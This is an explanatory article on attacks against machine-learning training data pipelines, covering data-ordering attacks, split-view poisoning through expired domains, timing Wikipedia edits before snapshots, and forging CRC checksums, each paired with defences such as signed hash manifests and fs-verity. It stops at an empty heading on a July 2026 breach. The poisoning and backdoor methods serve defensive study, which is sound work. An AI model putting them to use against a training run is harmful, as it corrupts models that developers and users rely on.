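# Training data pipelines as an attack surface: storage, content delivery networks, distributed workers and the order of data

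## The path from stored data to a training step

A training data pipeline is the chain of storage systems, networks and programs that carries examples from where an organisation keeps them to the machines that train a machine-learning model. In a small project, the chain is one program reading one disk. A large training run reads from cloud storage through caches and content delivery networks, shuffles the examples, prepares them on CPUs and divides them among hundreds or thousands of accelerators (the chips, usually GPUs, that do the arithmetic). Different companies and teams run different parts of the chain. Someone who controls one part can change what the model learns from while the dataset the training team has on file looks unchanged.

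Most research on attacks against training data has dealt with poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters examples. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) extended this research to attacks that change only the order in which examples reach the model.

Order can matter because of the way models train. A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Stochastic gradient descent, which in some variant trains nearly all deep neural networks, takes a small random draw of examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions on them are. It then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and takes the next draw. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BatchWeave*, write one such step as

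θₛ₊₁ = θₛ − η ∇L(Bₛ; θₛ)

where θₛ stands for the weights at step s, Bₛ for the examples in that step, ∇L for the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Each gradient depends on the weights that all earlier steps left behind.

A *sample* is one training item, such as an image with its label or a fixed-length sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A *shard* is a file that holds many samples. An *epoch* is one pass through the whole dataset. A *rank* is one numbered training process, usually running on one accelerator, and the *global batch* is the set of samples that all ranks together use for one update of the weights.

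For example, a language model might train on 10 million sequences of 4,096 tokens, stored in 1,000 shards of 10,000 sequences each. With a global batch of 1,000 sequences, each of 100 ranks gets ten per step, and a single pass over the data takes 10,000 steps. At four bytes per token, a sequence takes up about 16 kilobytes, a shard 164 megabytes and the dataset 164 gigabytes. Real runs are much bigger. Marin, an open AI lab that publishes its training records, trained its 32-billion-parameter model on about 6.4 trillion tokens, mostly in global batches of 8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The single pass is realistic, however. *MegaScale-Data* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes ByteDance's data system, treats single-epoch training as the typical case for large models. If a sequence is missed in such a run, the model never trains on it.

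### Following one sequence

*Zephon* (Böther, Wills and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "sample pointer" for an address made up of a dataset, a shard and a position. For example, a sample pointer could identify the sequence at position 4,217 in shard 318 of a dataset, counting from zero.

The shard may have started with a dataset host, a site that distributes datasets to the public. The publisher uploads a file, and the host decides which bytes to serve when someone downloads it by name. The training team puts its copy on a network file system or in an object store, a service such as Amazon S3 that keeps whole files under names. The storage provider controls this stage and returns bytes in response to requests for a file or part of one. *Making a Dataloader for Scale and Flexibility Without Compromises* (Madsen, 2026) describes such a set-up at Guide Labs, a company that trains interpretable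 models. Its 1.1 trillion tokens, about 4 terabytes, are stored on Oracle's file service, and each rank reads only the bytes it needs. When sequences have a fixed length, a rank can calculate where each one starts. The sequence in our example starts 4,217 × 16,384 bytes into its shard.

The bytes then cross a network, often to a cache, which keeps a nearby copy to avoid repeated reads from storage. The cache returns the bytes it received from storage, which are out of date if the original has since changed. The platform team, the engineers who run the cluster, usually controls the cache.

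The *data loader*, the software that reads, shuffles, prepares and batches samples, determines which sequence to read and when. Its shuffle starts from a *seed*, a number that determines everything a pseudorandom generator outputs. In Madsen's loader, a function takes the seed and a place in the run, and returns a sample. Suppose it assigns our sequence to place 7,250,436. At 1,000 sequences per step, that place falls in step 7,250. The full list of these assignments is the *schedule*, which gives the intended sample identifiers for every step, in order. It need not exist as a file, since the loader can compute each entry when it needs it. The training team picks the seed, but the library's maintainers write the code that turns it into an order. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) points out that anyone who learns the seed can also work out the batch order.

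A *preprocessing worker*, which is a process or machine, then turns stored records into the arrays of numbers the model accepts. It has little to do if the records are already tokenized, but with raw data it decodes images, tokenizes text, splits long documents and packs short ones together. One record may then become several samples, or several records may become one. Böther and colleagues warn that merely changing the number of workers can silently change the output, which loaders with "elastic determinism" are designed to prevent. Library maintainers write the worker's code and the platform team runs it. Where the worker runs also affects who has access to the data. Sun and colleagues distinguish workers on the training machines themselves, workers in a separate pool that send batches over the network, and workers that write finished batches to an object store for the ranks to collect.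 In the last arrangement, the storage provider handles the data twice, first as stored records and then as finished batches that no longer match any published dataset.

Finally, a rank receives the sequence. Madsen's loader assigns places to ranks in turn, so with 100 ranks, rank 36 takes places 36, 136, 236 and so on, and place 7,250,436 is the fifth of its ten sequences for the step. The rank computes a gradient from those ten sequences. The ranks then average their gradients and all apply the same update, under the training team's control. Moving our sequence to rank 37 within the same step would change nothing beyond rounding, but moving it to step 9,000 would change its gradient because the weights will have changed by then. All ranks must still be on the same step. Sun and colleagues note that if some take their slices from a different global batch, the averaged gradient is corrupt.

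### Content, coverage and order

A training team can verify a pipeline by checking three properties. *Content* holds if the bytes that arrive under each sample's identifier match the bytes on record. *Coverage* holds if every intended sample arrives the intended number of times and no other samples arrive. *Order* holds if the samples arrive in the intended sequence. Teams usually check content with a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint computed from data in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. If a team has a hash on record for every sample, it can detect even one altered byte. Coverage and order need additional checks, because any of the three properties can fail while the other two hold.

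Ordinary poisoning corrupts the content of the training data. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a red pixel above every tank in a set of images, so that the model learns to label anything under a red pixel as a tank. Each image still reaches the model once, at its scheduled step.

A restart can break coverage. Loaders fetch batches in advance so that the accelerators don't have to wait. Suppose a machine crashes when the loader in the example run is 20 batches ahead, and the loader's saved position marks the last batch it fetched rather than the last one the ranks used. The restarted run skips those 20 batches, so their 20,000 sequences never reach the model. The other sequences arrive intact and in order. Madsen argues for designing prefetching and checkpointing (saving the state of a run so that it can resume) together, so that a restart neither skips nor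 repeats data.

One of Marin's mathematics datasets contained test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. The team corrected its preprocessing to drop the file, but the cluster had already cached the old version, and training read from the cache. The questions were intact but should have been excluded. The model then scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K under the standard prompt, because it had learned the questions in a different format. The team noticed the contamination because the score was so odd, and might well have mistaken a modest improvement for progress.

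The same run also shows why the order of data matters. Marin shuffled its data with a formula that visits every index exactly once, so it was guaranteed to cover the whole dataset. But the formula mixed the data poorly, and the team came to suspect that batches were drawing on correlated stretches of it. Near step 190,000, the training loss jumped to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out data did not change. The jump disappeared when Marin repeated the final phase with a better shuffle. The Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) attributes the fix to the new shuffle. The repeat run also used cleaner mathematics data, so its better benchmark scores can't be attributed to the shuffle alone.

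In this last case, the loader delivered exactly the order that the formula prescribed, so comparing deliveries with the schedule would not have revealed a problem. Checking the order therefore requires two separate tests, one of whether samples arrive as scheduled and one of whether the schedule is a decent random draw.

### Where an attacker can sit

Marin's faults were accidents. For deliberate interference, Shumailov and colleagues list five places where attack code could go, and remark that in large projects these may belong to "different principals". They don't say which. On rented machines the division would typically look like this:

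| Place for the attack code | Who usually controls it | What passes through |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system's file handling | Platform team or cloud provider | File requests and contents on one machine |
| Disk | Storage provider or hardware maker | Blocks of bytes, with no marked samples or labels |
| Sampling software | Library maintainers; the training team sets the seed | The schedule itself |
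| Distributed storage manager | Storage provider or platform team | Requests from many machines, across all shards |
| Prefetching code | Library maintainers or training team | Samples or batches shortly before use |

An attacker who can write data can change a sample's contents to anything. This is the broadest power an attacker can have, and also the easiest to catch, provided that somebody compares hashes after the point of attack. Hashing the files in the object store won't detect code that edits samples in the prefetch buffer.

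An attacker who can only reorder training data doesn't change any of its bytes. In two of the four variants that Shumailov and colleagues tested, the model still received the whole dataset with no sample overused, so counting samples would not reveal the attack either. An attacker who controls the sampling software can simply issue a different order, but one who controls a disk or storage manager has to wait for requests and return the wrong data. For example, the loader might request sequence 4,217 of shard 318 and receive sequence 4,218, which is equally genuine. A check catches this swap if it compares the returned sequence's hash with the one recorded for the requested address, but not if it only confirms that the hash appears somewhere in the dataset.

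The remaining power is access to the model. Shumailov and colleagues call an attacker "whitebox" if they can compute the model's loss directly and so know which samples currently have high loss. Their "blackbox" attacker has no access to the model and no prior knowledge of the data. This attacker trains a *surrogate model*, a stand-in, on the same batches as they pass through the pipeline, and ranks samples by the surrogate's losses. This requires computing power and readable samples, but a disk controller has little computing power and may not be able to read the samples. For a large language model, even a crude surrogate would probably need its own accelerators. If the dataset is public and the seed is known, though, an attacker could in principle compute a harmful order elsewhere and plant only that order. Whitebox access may also be more realistic than it sounds, since teams often keep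 saved copies of the weights in the same cloud storage as the data.

The attacker could even be the training team. On their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a firm that wants a sexist credit-scoring system it can pass off as fair. The firm assembles data that represent the whole population, then starts training on ten rich men and ten poor women. They report no experiment on this example. In experiments, changing only the order of the data has caused damage ranging from a modest loss of accuracy in *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) to the hidden triggers that Shumailov and colleagues planted in small image classifiers in their 2021 paper.

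### Why the shuffle goes unchecked

Shumailov and colleagues observe that stochastic gradient descent assumes uniform random sampling, "yet in practice this randomness is rarely tested or enforced". They say this in passing, without a survey of practice, but their mathematics suggests a reason. If every batch is equally likely to come next, the average gradient over possible draws equals the gradient over the full dataset. But the gradient of any single batch can be far from that average by chance, so one strange batch is weak evidence of biased sampling. The update formula also works the same way on a biased draw, so training continues without an error.

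Prabhu and colleagues examined the random number generators in 13 machine-learning frameworks and related libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. To their knowledge, none of these projects runs a standard battery of statistical tests on its generators. Most have light unit tests, many of which check that the same seed gives the same numbers. Marin's faulty shuffle would have passed a test like that because it was reproducible.

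Better tests of the random number generator still couldn't show any changes that caches, workers and prefetch buffers made to the order afterwards. A one-epoch run also produces only one ordering of its 10 million sequences, so there is no second pass to compare it against. Shumailov and colleagues draw a parallel with cryptography, where a rigged random number generator can undermine a payment network, and ask developers to show where the randomness that picked their batches came from.

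## Disks, object stores and caches

Between runs, training data usually sits in an object store or on a parallel file system, which spreads each file over many storage servers but appears to the cluster as one large disk. Once a run starts, the training machines often copy the shards they need onto their own solid-state drives. Linux also keeps recently read parts of those files in the page cache in memory. A sequence can therefore have four or five copies at once, and nothing guarantees that they match.

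Parallel file systems and object stores can both be tampered with, but in different ways. On a parallel file system, a program with write permission can overwrite 16 kilobytes in the middle of a shard without changing its name or size. Object stores don't allow edits in place, which Sun and colleagues give as one reason to build a training pipeline on one. Another is decentralised access, which lets any authorised machine read or write without going through a coordinating service. But a machine with write permission can usually replace an object by uploading a new one under the same name. If preprocessing workers have that permission so that they can deliver finished batches, one compromised worker may be able to replace stored shards, unless the team restricts each worker to its own part of the store.

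### One read, step by step

Mosaic Streaming is an open-source data loader from the company MosaicML. Suppose that shard 318 of the example run is in an S3 bucket, uncompressed, and that a rank needs sequence 4,217. According to MosaicML's *Source code for streaming.base.stream*, the loader fetches and checks the shard in the first five steps below, after which it can read the sequence:

1. The loader looks in its local directory for an index file, which lists every shard with its name, its size and any hashes that the dataset's creator recorded. If the index is missing, the loader downloads it from the same remote directory as the shards. It checks the format version, but it has nothing to check the hashes in the index against.
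2. It looks for shard 318 on the local drive. If the file is there, the loader uses it without hashing it.
3. Otherwise it requests the shard from the store. A cache on the way may answer with its own copy.
4. The bytes arrive, and the store's client software may compare them with a checksum that came along with them. The loader saves the file to the local drive.
5. If the team has switched on hash validation, the loader reads the file back and compares its hash with the one in the index.
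6. When the schedule calls for sequence 4,217, the loader reads its bytes from the file, through the page cache, into its own memory.

An attacker or an accident could interfere at nearly every step:

| Where the bytes are | How they could change | How an older copy could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Object store | Someone with write access uploads a different shard under the same name | Someone restores an earlier version |
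| Cache on the way | The cache's operator, or an intruder, edits the stored copy | The cache keeps answering with a copy it made before an update |
| Local drive | Another program writes to the file, or faulty or malicious drive firmware returns other bytes | An earlier run left its files behind |
| Memory | A hardware fault or a privileged program alters them | The loader keeps using data it read before an update |

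An object store is unlikely to return an old version by accident. Google Cloud guarantees that once a write to its store succeeds, every later read gets the new object. The guarantee doesn't cover publicly readable objects that the owner allows caches to keep. Caches can� serve an old copy until its set lifetime runs out, and Google's store ignores a reader's request to bypass the cache.

A reader that fetches a shard in pieces can end up with parts of two different versions if someone overwrites the shard between requests. To prevent this, the reader can specify the object's generation number, which identifies a single version, in every request.

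### What storage systems check by default

Amazon made integrity checks the default in its S3 client software around the end of 2024. According to AWS's *Data Integrity Protections for Amazon S3*, the client computes a checksum before upload, and S3 computes its own, compares the two and stores the checksum in the object's metadata. On download, S3 returns that checksum with the data, and the client raises an error if the bytes don't match. If an uploader sends no checksum, S3 computes one with CRC64NVME. Teams can choose a stronger algorithm, such as SHA-256, a cryptographic hash listed in AWS's *Checking object integrity in Amazon S3*. In April 2026, AWS added five more algorithms, for a total of ten, without changing the default (*Amazon S3 now supports five additional checksum algorithms*, 2026).

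The client skips the download check if it doesn't support the stored checksum's algorithm. Amazon's current command-line tool uses CRC64NVME by default, but its Python library supports that algorithm only with an extra component installed. A team that uploads shards with the command-line tool and reads them with the Python library, without that component, would apparently get no download check.

Partial reads are a bigger gap because training systems use them so often. In Sun and colleagues' design, for example, each rank fetches only its own slice of a finished batch. Google Cloud's *Data validation and change detection with checksums* explains that a stored checksum covers the complete object, so a client can't use it to check part of one. Google's gRPC interface instead attaches a separate checksum to every chunk it sends, and Google recommends it for applications that read ranges. According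 to Alibaba Cloud's *Data validation (Python SDK V1)*, that SDK's check also excludes range downloads. With some of Google's client libraries, even complete downloads go unchecked unless the application checks them.

Many other providers rent out storage that works with Amazon's client software. Xuanwo (2025), in *aws s3 sdk breaks its compatible services*, reported that the software's new default checks broke compatibility with nearly all of these services. Developers of Apache Iceberg, a widely used table format for large datasets, proposed switching the checks off. A team that uses one of these storage services may therefore lack protections that Amazon's documentation describes as standard.

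Mosaic Streaming's hash validation is off by default and works only if the dataset's creator recorded hashes when writing the shards. MosaicML's *Shard Retrieval* explains how to turn it on and warns that it may slow down loading. For the example run, the delay would be small. At a gigabyte per second, a realistic SHA-256 speed for one processor core on recent hardware, hashing a 164-megabyte shard takes about a sixth of a second.

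### Checksums and cryptographic hashes

CRC32C, the checksum that Google recommends, treats a file as one binary number, divides it by a fixed constant using arithmetic without carries, and keeps the 32-bit remainder. Random damage leaves that remainder unchanged about once in 4.3 billion cases. The checksum therefore protects well against faulty cables and memory, and Google presents it as protection against corruption.

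It doesn't protect against someone who changes the data on purpose, because carry-free division is linear. For two files of the same length, where d marks the bits in which they differ and ⊕ means "flip the marked bits",

CRC(a ⊕ d) = CRC(a) ⊕ L(d)

and L(d) depends only on which bits changed, whatever the rest of the file contains. The effects of separate changes also combine by the same flipping rule. So an attacker can replace sequence 4,217 with another text, work out what that did to the checksum, and make a second change that cancels the effect. Four freely chosen bytes are enough.

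In tokenized data, four arbitrary bytes would probably not form a valid token, but the attacker can spread the correction across many tokens. They pick about 40 places in the shard where either of two tokens would look natural. Each swap flips a known pattern of the checksum's 32 bits, so finding a set of swaps that restores the original value means solving 32 linear equations, which a laptop does instantly. SHA-256 has no known structure of this kind, so the best general method for matching a given value is to keep trying inputs, which takes around 2²⁵⁶ tries on average.

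An attacker with write access to the bucket can upload an altered shard without forging a matching checksum, because S3 computes a new one and every later download passes the check. Using SHA-256 makes no difference, since S3 computes that from the altered shard too. Mosaic Streaming's validation has the same weakness because the expected hashes are in the index file, next to the shards. Someone who can write to that directory can replace both a shard and its index entry.

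A team can detect a deliberate change only if it uses a cryptographic hash and keeps the expected value somewhere the attacker can't write, such as in a signed manifest. An attacker can make altered data match a CRC even when the CRC is stored safely, and can replace a SHA-256 value stored beside the data. A team that keeps its list of SHA-256 values elsewhere could have AWS S3 recompute the checksums of billions of stored objects in one job, without downloading them, and compare the results with the list. This would expose a swap by an outsider or a compromised worker, but not one by Amazon, because its computers calculate the checksums.

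### The gap between checking and using

Even a correct check verifies the bytes only at the moment it runs. MosaicML's loader hashes a shard after download and then reads samples from the file for as long as it stays on the drive, perhaps for days. Any program running under the same account could alter the file after the check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

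Compressed shards have a slightly different version of this problem. The loader hashes the compressed bytes in memory and decompresses those same bytes, so nobody can swap the file between the two steps. But it then writes the decompressed shard to the drive, and training reads that file without the loader ever checking it against a hash.

Restarting a run increases the risk, because the loader accepts any shard already in its local directory. If the team hasn't named a directory, the loader creates a temporary one and stops with an error if that directory already exists, which keeps out leftover or planted files. Teams that want to reuse downloaded shards have to name a directory, and the loader then uses whatever is there, including the old index. If someone corrects the dataset in the bucket and restarts the run, training can continue on the uncorrected copy. Hash validation wouldn't help,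 because the loader doesn't hash files that are already present.

A stale copy of this general kind, in the cluster's cache, contaminated Marin's 32-billion-parameter run with GSM8K test questions. The questions were in a bundle from Dolmino, a collection of training data. The run used the stale copy during its "cooldown", the final phase in which the learning rate falls, over 32,000 steps and about 1.07 trillion tokens.

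Marin investigated the model's odd GSM8K score because it depended so much on the wording of the prompt. The model did badly on the default test prompts, which contain calculator annotations inside the worked arithmetic. The leaked questions lacked these annotations, and with prompts in their format the model's performance looked much more reasonable. Marin then abandoned the cooldown and repeated it from step 160,000 with new mathematics data and a new shuffle, and the GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1. The second attempt used about a sixth of all the tokens that went into the finished model, which gives some idea of how much extra training the stale file and the shuffle fault together caused. The leak may not explain all of the first attempt's weakness in mathematics, since that model also did poorly on MATH, a benchmark that Marin had no reason to think was contaminated.

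Hashing would have caught the stale bundle only with an up-to-date list of hashes. Nobody had tampered with the cached file, so it presumably still matched the hash of the bundle as first downloaded. A list made after the correction would have left out the test file, so the check would have had to reject unlisted files as well as altered ones.

### Verification at every read

Linux can detect much of the tampering on a local drive by checking data each time it is read from the disk, using a feature called fs-verity for single files. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page explains that the system hashes a file in blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and combines the hashes into a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with a single value at the top that depends on every block. The file then becomes read-only, and reading any block that doesn't match the tree fails. Because the check runs whenever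 data moves from the drive into memory, even malicious drive firmware can't change the contents unnoticed.

The hash tree takes up only about 1/127 of the file's size, or 1.3 megabytes for the example shard and 1.3 gigabytes for the whole 164-gigabyte dataset. Reading a file from start to finish stays fast, because one block of hashes covers 128 blocks of data and is nearly always in memory already. Random reads are slower, and a loader that shuffles individual sequences makes many of them. One sequence fills four data blocks, so in the worst case the system fetches one block of hashes for every four blocks of data, plus an occasional block from higher up the tree. This overhead would shrink as more of the tree was cached in memory. Loaders that normally bypass the page cache for speed can't do so here, because fs-verity sends their reads through it.

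By itself, fs-verity detects only accidental corruption. An attacker can delete a protected file and substitute another with its own valid hash tree, or swap the names of shards 318 and 319. To catch this, the loader must get the file's fs-verity digest, a hash of data that includes the root of the tree, from the operating system and compare it with a trusted value for shard 318. This request takes the same short time for a file of any size. The trusted list must contain fs-verity digests, which differ from ordinary SHA-256 hashes of the files.

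The kernel documentation lists fs-verity support in three local file systems, ext4, f2fs and btrfs, so it does not cover the copies on a parallel file system. Brauner (2026), in *[GIT PULL 13/16 for v7.2] vfs iomap* submitted groundwork for adding XFS, another common choice for large local drives.

A related feature, dm-verity, protects a whole read-only drive or partition with one hash tree. The tree also covers the blocks that hold file names and directories, so swapping two shards' names would make verification fail. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, all of this protection depends on the top hash, which the system has to receive from a trusted source. A loader can't download new shards to such a drive or evict old ones, so the team has to prepare the full image in advance. That is practical for a dataset of 164 gigabytes but much less so for one of hundreds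 of terabytes.

On machines short of memory or processing power, dm-verity can be set to check each block only the first time it is read. According to the kernel documentation, this misses tampering while the system is running. That might matter little for a single-epoch run, which needs most blocks only once, but a run with several epochs would not recheck blocks after the first epoch.

Both features rely on the operating system to do the checking, so an attacker with full control of the machine can switch them off. Neither rechecks data once it is in the page cache or in the loader's memory, where it may wait in a prefetch buffer. If a compromised loader requests sequence 4,218 when the schedule specifies 4,217, the read still succeeds because the drive returns a genuine block.

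## Web downloads, content delivery networks and dataset hosts

A hash tree on a local drive shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone built the tree. If the team downloaded the wrong file, every later check against the tree will still pass. Teams usually download public training data over the web, often from an organisation other than the one that made the dataset.

### Edge servers and encrypted connections

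A content delivery network (CDN) is a set of servers in many cities that deliver a publisher's files. When a machine requests a dataset shard, the network sends the request to a nearby "edge" server. If that server has a copy stored under the requested address, it returns the copy. Otherwise it fetches the shard from the publisher's own server, called the origin, and keeps a copy for later requests. The publisher can have a copy removed before it expires.

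Two clusters that request the same address at the same time can get different files, because each edge server keeps its own copy. If the publisher has just replaced shard 318, an edge server in Frankfurt may still return the old version, while one in Oregon that had no copy fetches the new one. An intruder on a single edge server could alter the shard for nearby trainers only, and the publisher would not notice the change if it downloaded the file from another city.

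HTTPS protects a file in transit but doesn't show that it is the right version. The server presents a certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms that the holder controls the domain name, and proves that it has the matching private key. After that, nobody along the route can read the traffic or change it unnoticed. The client knows that the bytes came from a server entitled to answer for that name, normally the edge server if the site uses a CDN. But the edge copy may be old, someone may have overwritten the original, or the domain may have a new owner.

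Someone who buys an expired domain can easily get a certificate for it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues report buying expired domains that image datasets still pointed to and getting valid certificates for them from Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority.

### Datasets that are lists of links

Publishers release many image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who trains on such a dataset downloads the images from the sites that host them. LAION-5B, one of the largest, has five billion entries, and its images would fill several hundred terabytes.

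In *split-view poisoning*, the dataset's list of links stays fixed but the content behind it changes, so the trainer sees something different from what the publisher saw. The simplest way is to buy an expired domain. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every later download gets the attacker's images. The attacker can't change the captions or add links.

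Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which of the expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, and how many images $1,000 would buy. Their published results also cover a few datasets from 2023:

| Dataset | Released | Image links | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
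|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | at least 0.02% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be vulnerable too. The team checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that they could already buy domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting links, and some domains had lapsed in the meantime. At July 2023 prices, the domains hosting 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, cost $60 a year.

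That is more than an attacker would need. To test the effect without endangering anyone, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-and-text model on it. They chose images that had useful captions and came from domains that cost $1,000 in total. Altering only 0.00025% of the dataset made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts and got a chosen image flagged as unsafe in more than 90%.

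People were also still downloading these lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset, logged the requests and answered them all with a "not found" error. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's links on their domains, including links on all six. By this strict measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. About 77% of the traffic carried a browser name and version that img2dataset, the most popular downloader, sends with every request. A hostile server could use that label to send altered images to dataset downloaders and the originals to everyone else, including a publisher who checks the links in a browser.

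The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had both changed hands and started serving different images. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, where a domain speculator was answering every image request to it with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but they had only numerical summaries of that dataset's original images to compare against.

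### Hashes and the images they reject

Carlini and colleagues proposed that the publisher record a SHA-256 hash of every image when first collecting it, and that the downloader discard any image that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning as long as the list of hashes is genuine.

Six datasets adopted the proposal after the researchers contacted their publishers: both Conceptual Captions datasets, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset that users have to turn on. Three newer datasets, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came out without hashes in 2023, after the first version of the paper had described the attack.

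Publishing hashes achieves little if downloaders ignore them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, already had hashes, but for each, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them. Hashes also need to cover the image itself. Those released earlier for LAION-5B were computed from each link and its caption, which stay the same even if the link returns a different image.

Strict hash checking discards a lot of data. The researchers had 3.3 million images from a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A trainer who insisted on matches would have discarded 1.8 million available images and kept a third of the dataset. Most of the rejected images had probably changed for innocent reasons. Websites resize images, crop them or save them in a more compact format, and any of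 these edits changes the hash completely.

The check thus protects content but reduces coverage. The loss probably isn't random, since a site that re-encodes its pictures tends to do so for all of them, so whole sources may drop out together. Two teams that use the same list and the same check a few years apart will train on different sets of images.

COYO-700M uses a *perceptual* hash, which changes little when an image is resized or compressed. This keeps more of the data but gives up security, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues concluded that avoiding this trade-off would take a new kind of defence. A publisher can avoid the problem by hosting the images itself, if it has the money and the right to do so.

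### Editing a page just before a snapshot

A hash check can't detect poisoned text if the publisher's own copy contains it. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to scrape its live pages, so trainers use its periodic snapshots. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot process copies an article before the revert, the bad text stays in that snapshot permanently. Every trainer who downloads the snapshot then gets the same bytes, and the hash check passes. Carlini and colleagues use the term *frontrunning* for an attack that exploits this timing.

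It works because an attacker can predict when each article's turn will come. At the time of the study, English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs each took a block of articles and copied them in order of their ID numbers, which took nearly a day altogether. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published the start times, and the programs ran at about the same speed each time. The time tᵢ at which article i gets copied is therefore roughly

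tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

where t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, and "prev" marks the same times for the previous one.

Wikipedia didn't publish tᵢ,prev, the time when article i was copied for the previous snapshot, but an attacker can work it out from the public edit history. The article was copied after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first edit that doesn't. These edits may be days apart, but articles are copied in order, so the edit histories of the articles just before and after it narrow the range. Most of the researchers' predictions of copying times for the next snapshot were right to within about half an hour.

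An attacker has to edit an article before the snapshot captures it, but late enough that editors don't have time to undo the change. Using 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They calculated each article's chance of carrying a malicious edit into the snapshot if the attacker chose the best moment to edit. Under pessimistic assumptions about timing, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. The median across 35 other language editions was higher, at 8.2%, and the maximum was 25.3%, mostly because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots.

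In practice, nobody would poison 6.5% of a dataset this way, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. But poisoning attacks need far less than that, and an attacker interested in one topic could concentrate on a few dozen articles. The researchers made no edits themselves.

The paper proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker couldn't time an edit to land just before an article was copied. Since moderators took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or nearly 90%, of articles from a single bad edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. In the edit records, lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day raised the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither remedy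 would do much for rarely visited articles, or against edits subtle enough to pass human review. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper was published.

### Downloading from the Hugging Face Hub

Language-model teams often get finished datasets from a central host instead. The largest is Hugging Face's Hub, which stores each dataset as a repository under Git, the version-control system programmers use for source code. A client requests a file by repository, path and *revision*. The Hub finds the version the revision refers to and directs the client to the stored bytes, usually through a CDN.

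The default revision is "main", the latest version. If the publisher uploads a correction between two runs, or somebody steals the publisher's password and uploads malicious files, the second run gets the new files even though the team's code hasn't changed. To avoid this, a team can *pin* the revision by giving a commit identifier, a long string that Git computes by hashing a listing of the repository's contents, so changing any file produces a different identifier. A version label such as "v1.0" is weaker because the repository's owner can move it to other files.

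Pinning ensures that the team requests one exact version, but the team still needs to check the hashes of the files it receives, in case the Hub or the CDN returns the wrong bytes. Git normally identifies commits with SHA-1, a hash function that researchers have broken, so a careful team would also record a SHA-256 hash of each file.

A pin also keeps the version's mistakes, even after the publisher has corrected them. If the pinned dataset is a list of web addresses, the pin keeps the list unchanged but not the images at those addresses, which remain open to split-view poisoning. The owner can also delete the repository, which makes pinned requests fail.

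### Training straight from the host

A team can also skip the download and let its preprocessing workers read from the Hub throughout the run. According to Hugging Face's *Streaming datasets* (2025), the company's researchers wanted this because, while training a small language model, they at one point waited three hours before each run for data to reach the cluster. After months of work on the software, streaming to 64 GPUs with 256 workers was at least as fast as reading from local solid-state drives.

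In an early test, the workers sent the Hub over 100,000 requests in under a minute, and the Hub blocked the researchers' address. Each worker was setting up the dataset on its own, so each requested the file list separately. In the new version, the first worker fetches the list and saves it locally for the others, which cuts the number of start-up requests by a factor of up to 100.

In the old arrangement, workers could in principle have started from different versions of an unpinned dataset if someone updated it while they were starting. Now they all share one file list, so an error in the host's response affects every worker. If shard 318 is missing from the list, for example, no worker will request it. A team can catch this by comparing the list with its own manifest (a list of the dataset's files and their hashes) before the first training step.

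Content is harder to check when it is streamed. By default, the software reads Parquet, a common file format, in pieces of at least 32 mebibytes, so a 164-megabyte shard would take about five requests. A whole-file hash can't be checked until the last piece arrives, and by then the ranks may already have trained on the first piece. After the run, the team has no local copy to examine.

Streaming a dataset requires the host to be honest and available for the weeks or months of the training run, rather than the few hours needed for a one-time download, and a block or an outage can stop training. The host also sees which account is requesting data and which part it needs next, so a dishonest host, or an intruder who controlled one, could give altered data to a single customer. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs of what datasets contain, modelled on the logs that web browsers use to catch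 fraudulent certificates, so that clients can confirm they all received the same data.

### The July 2026 breach

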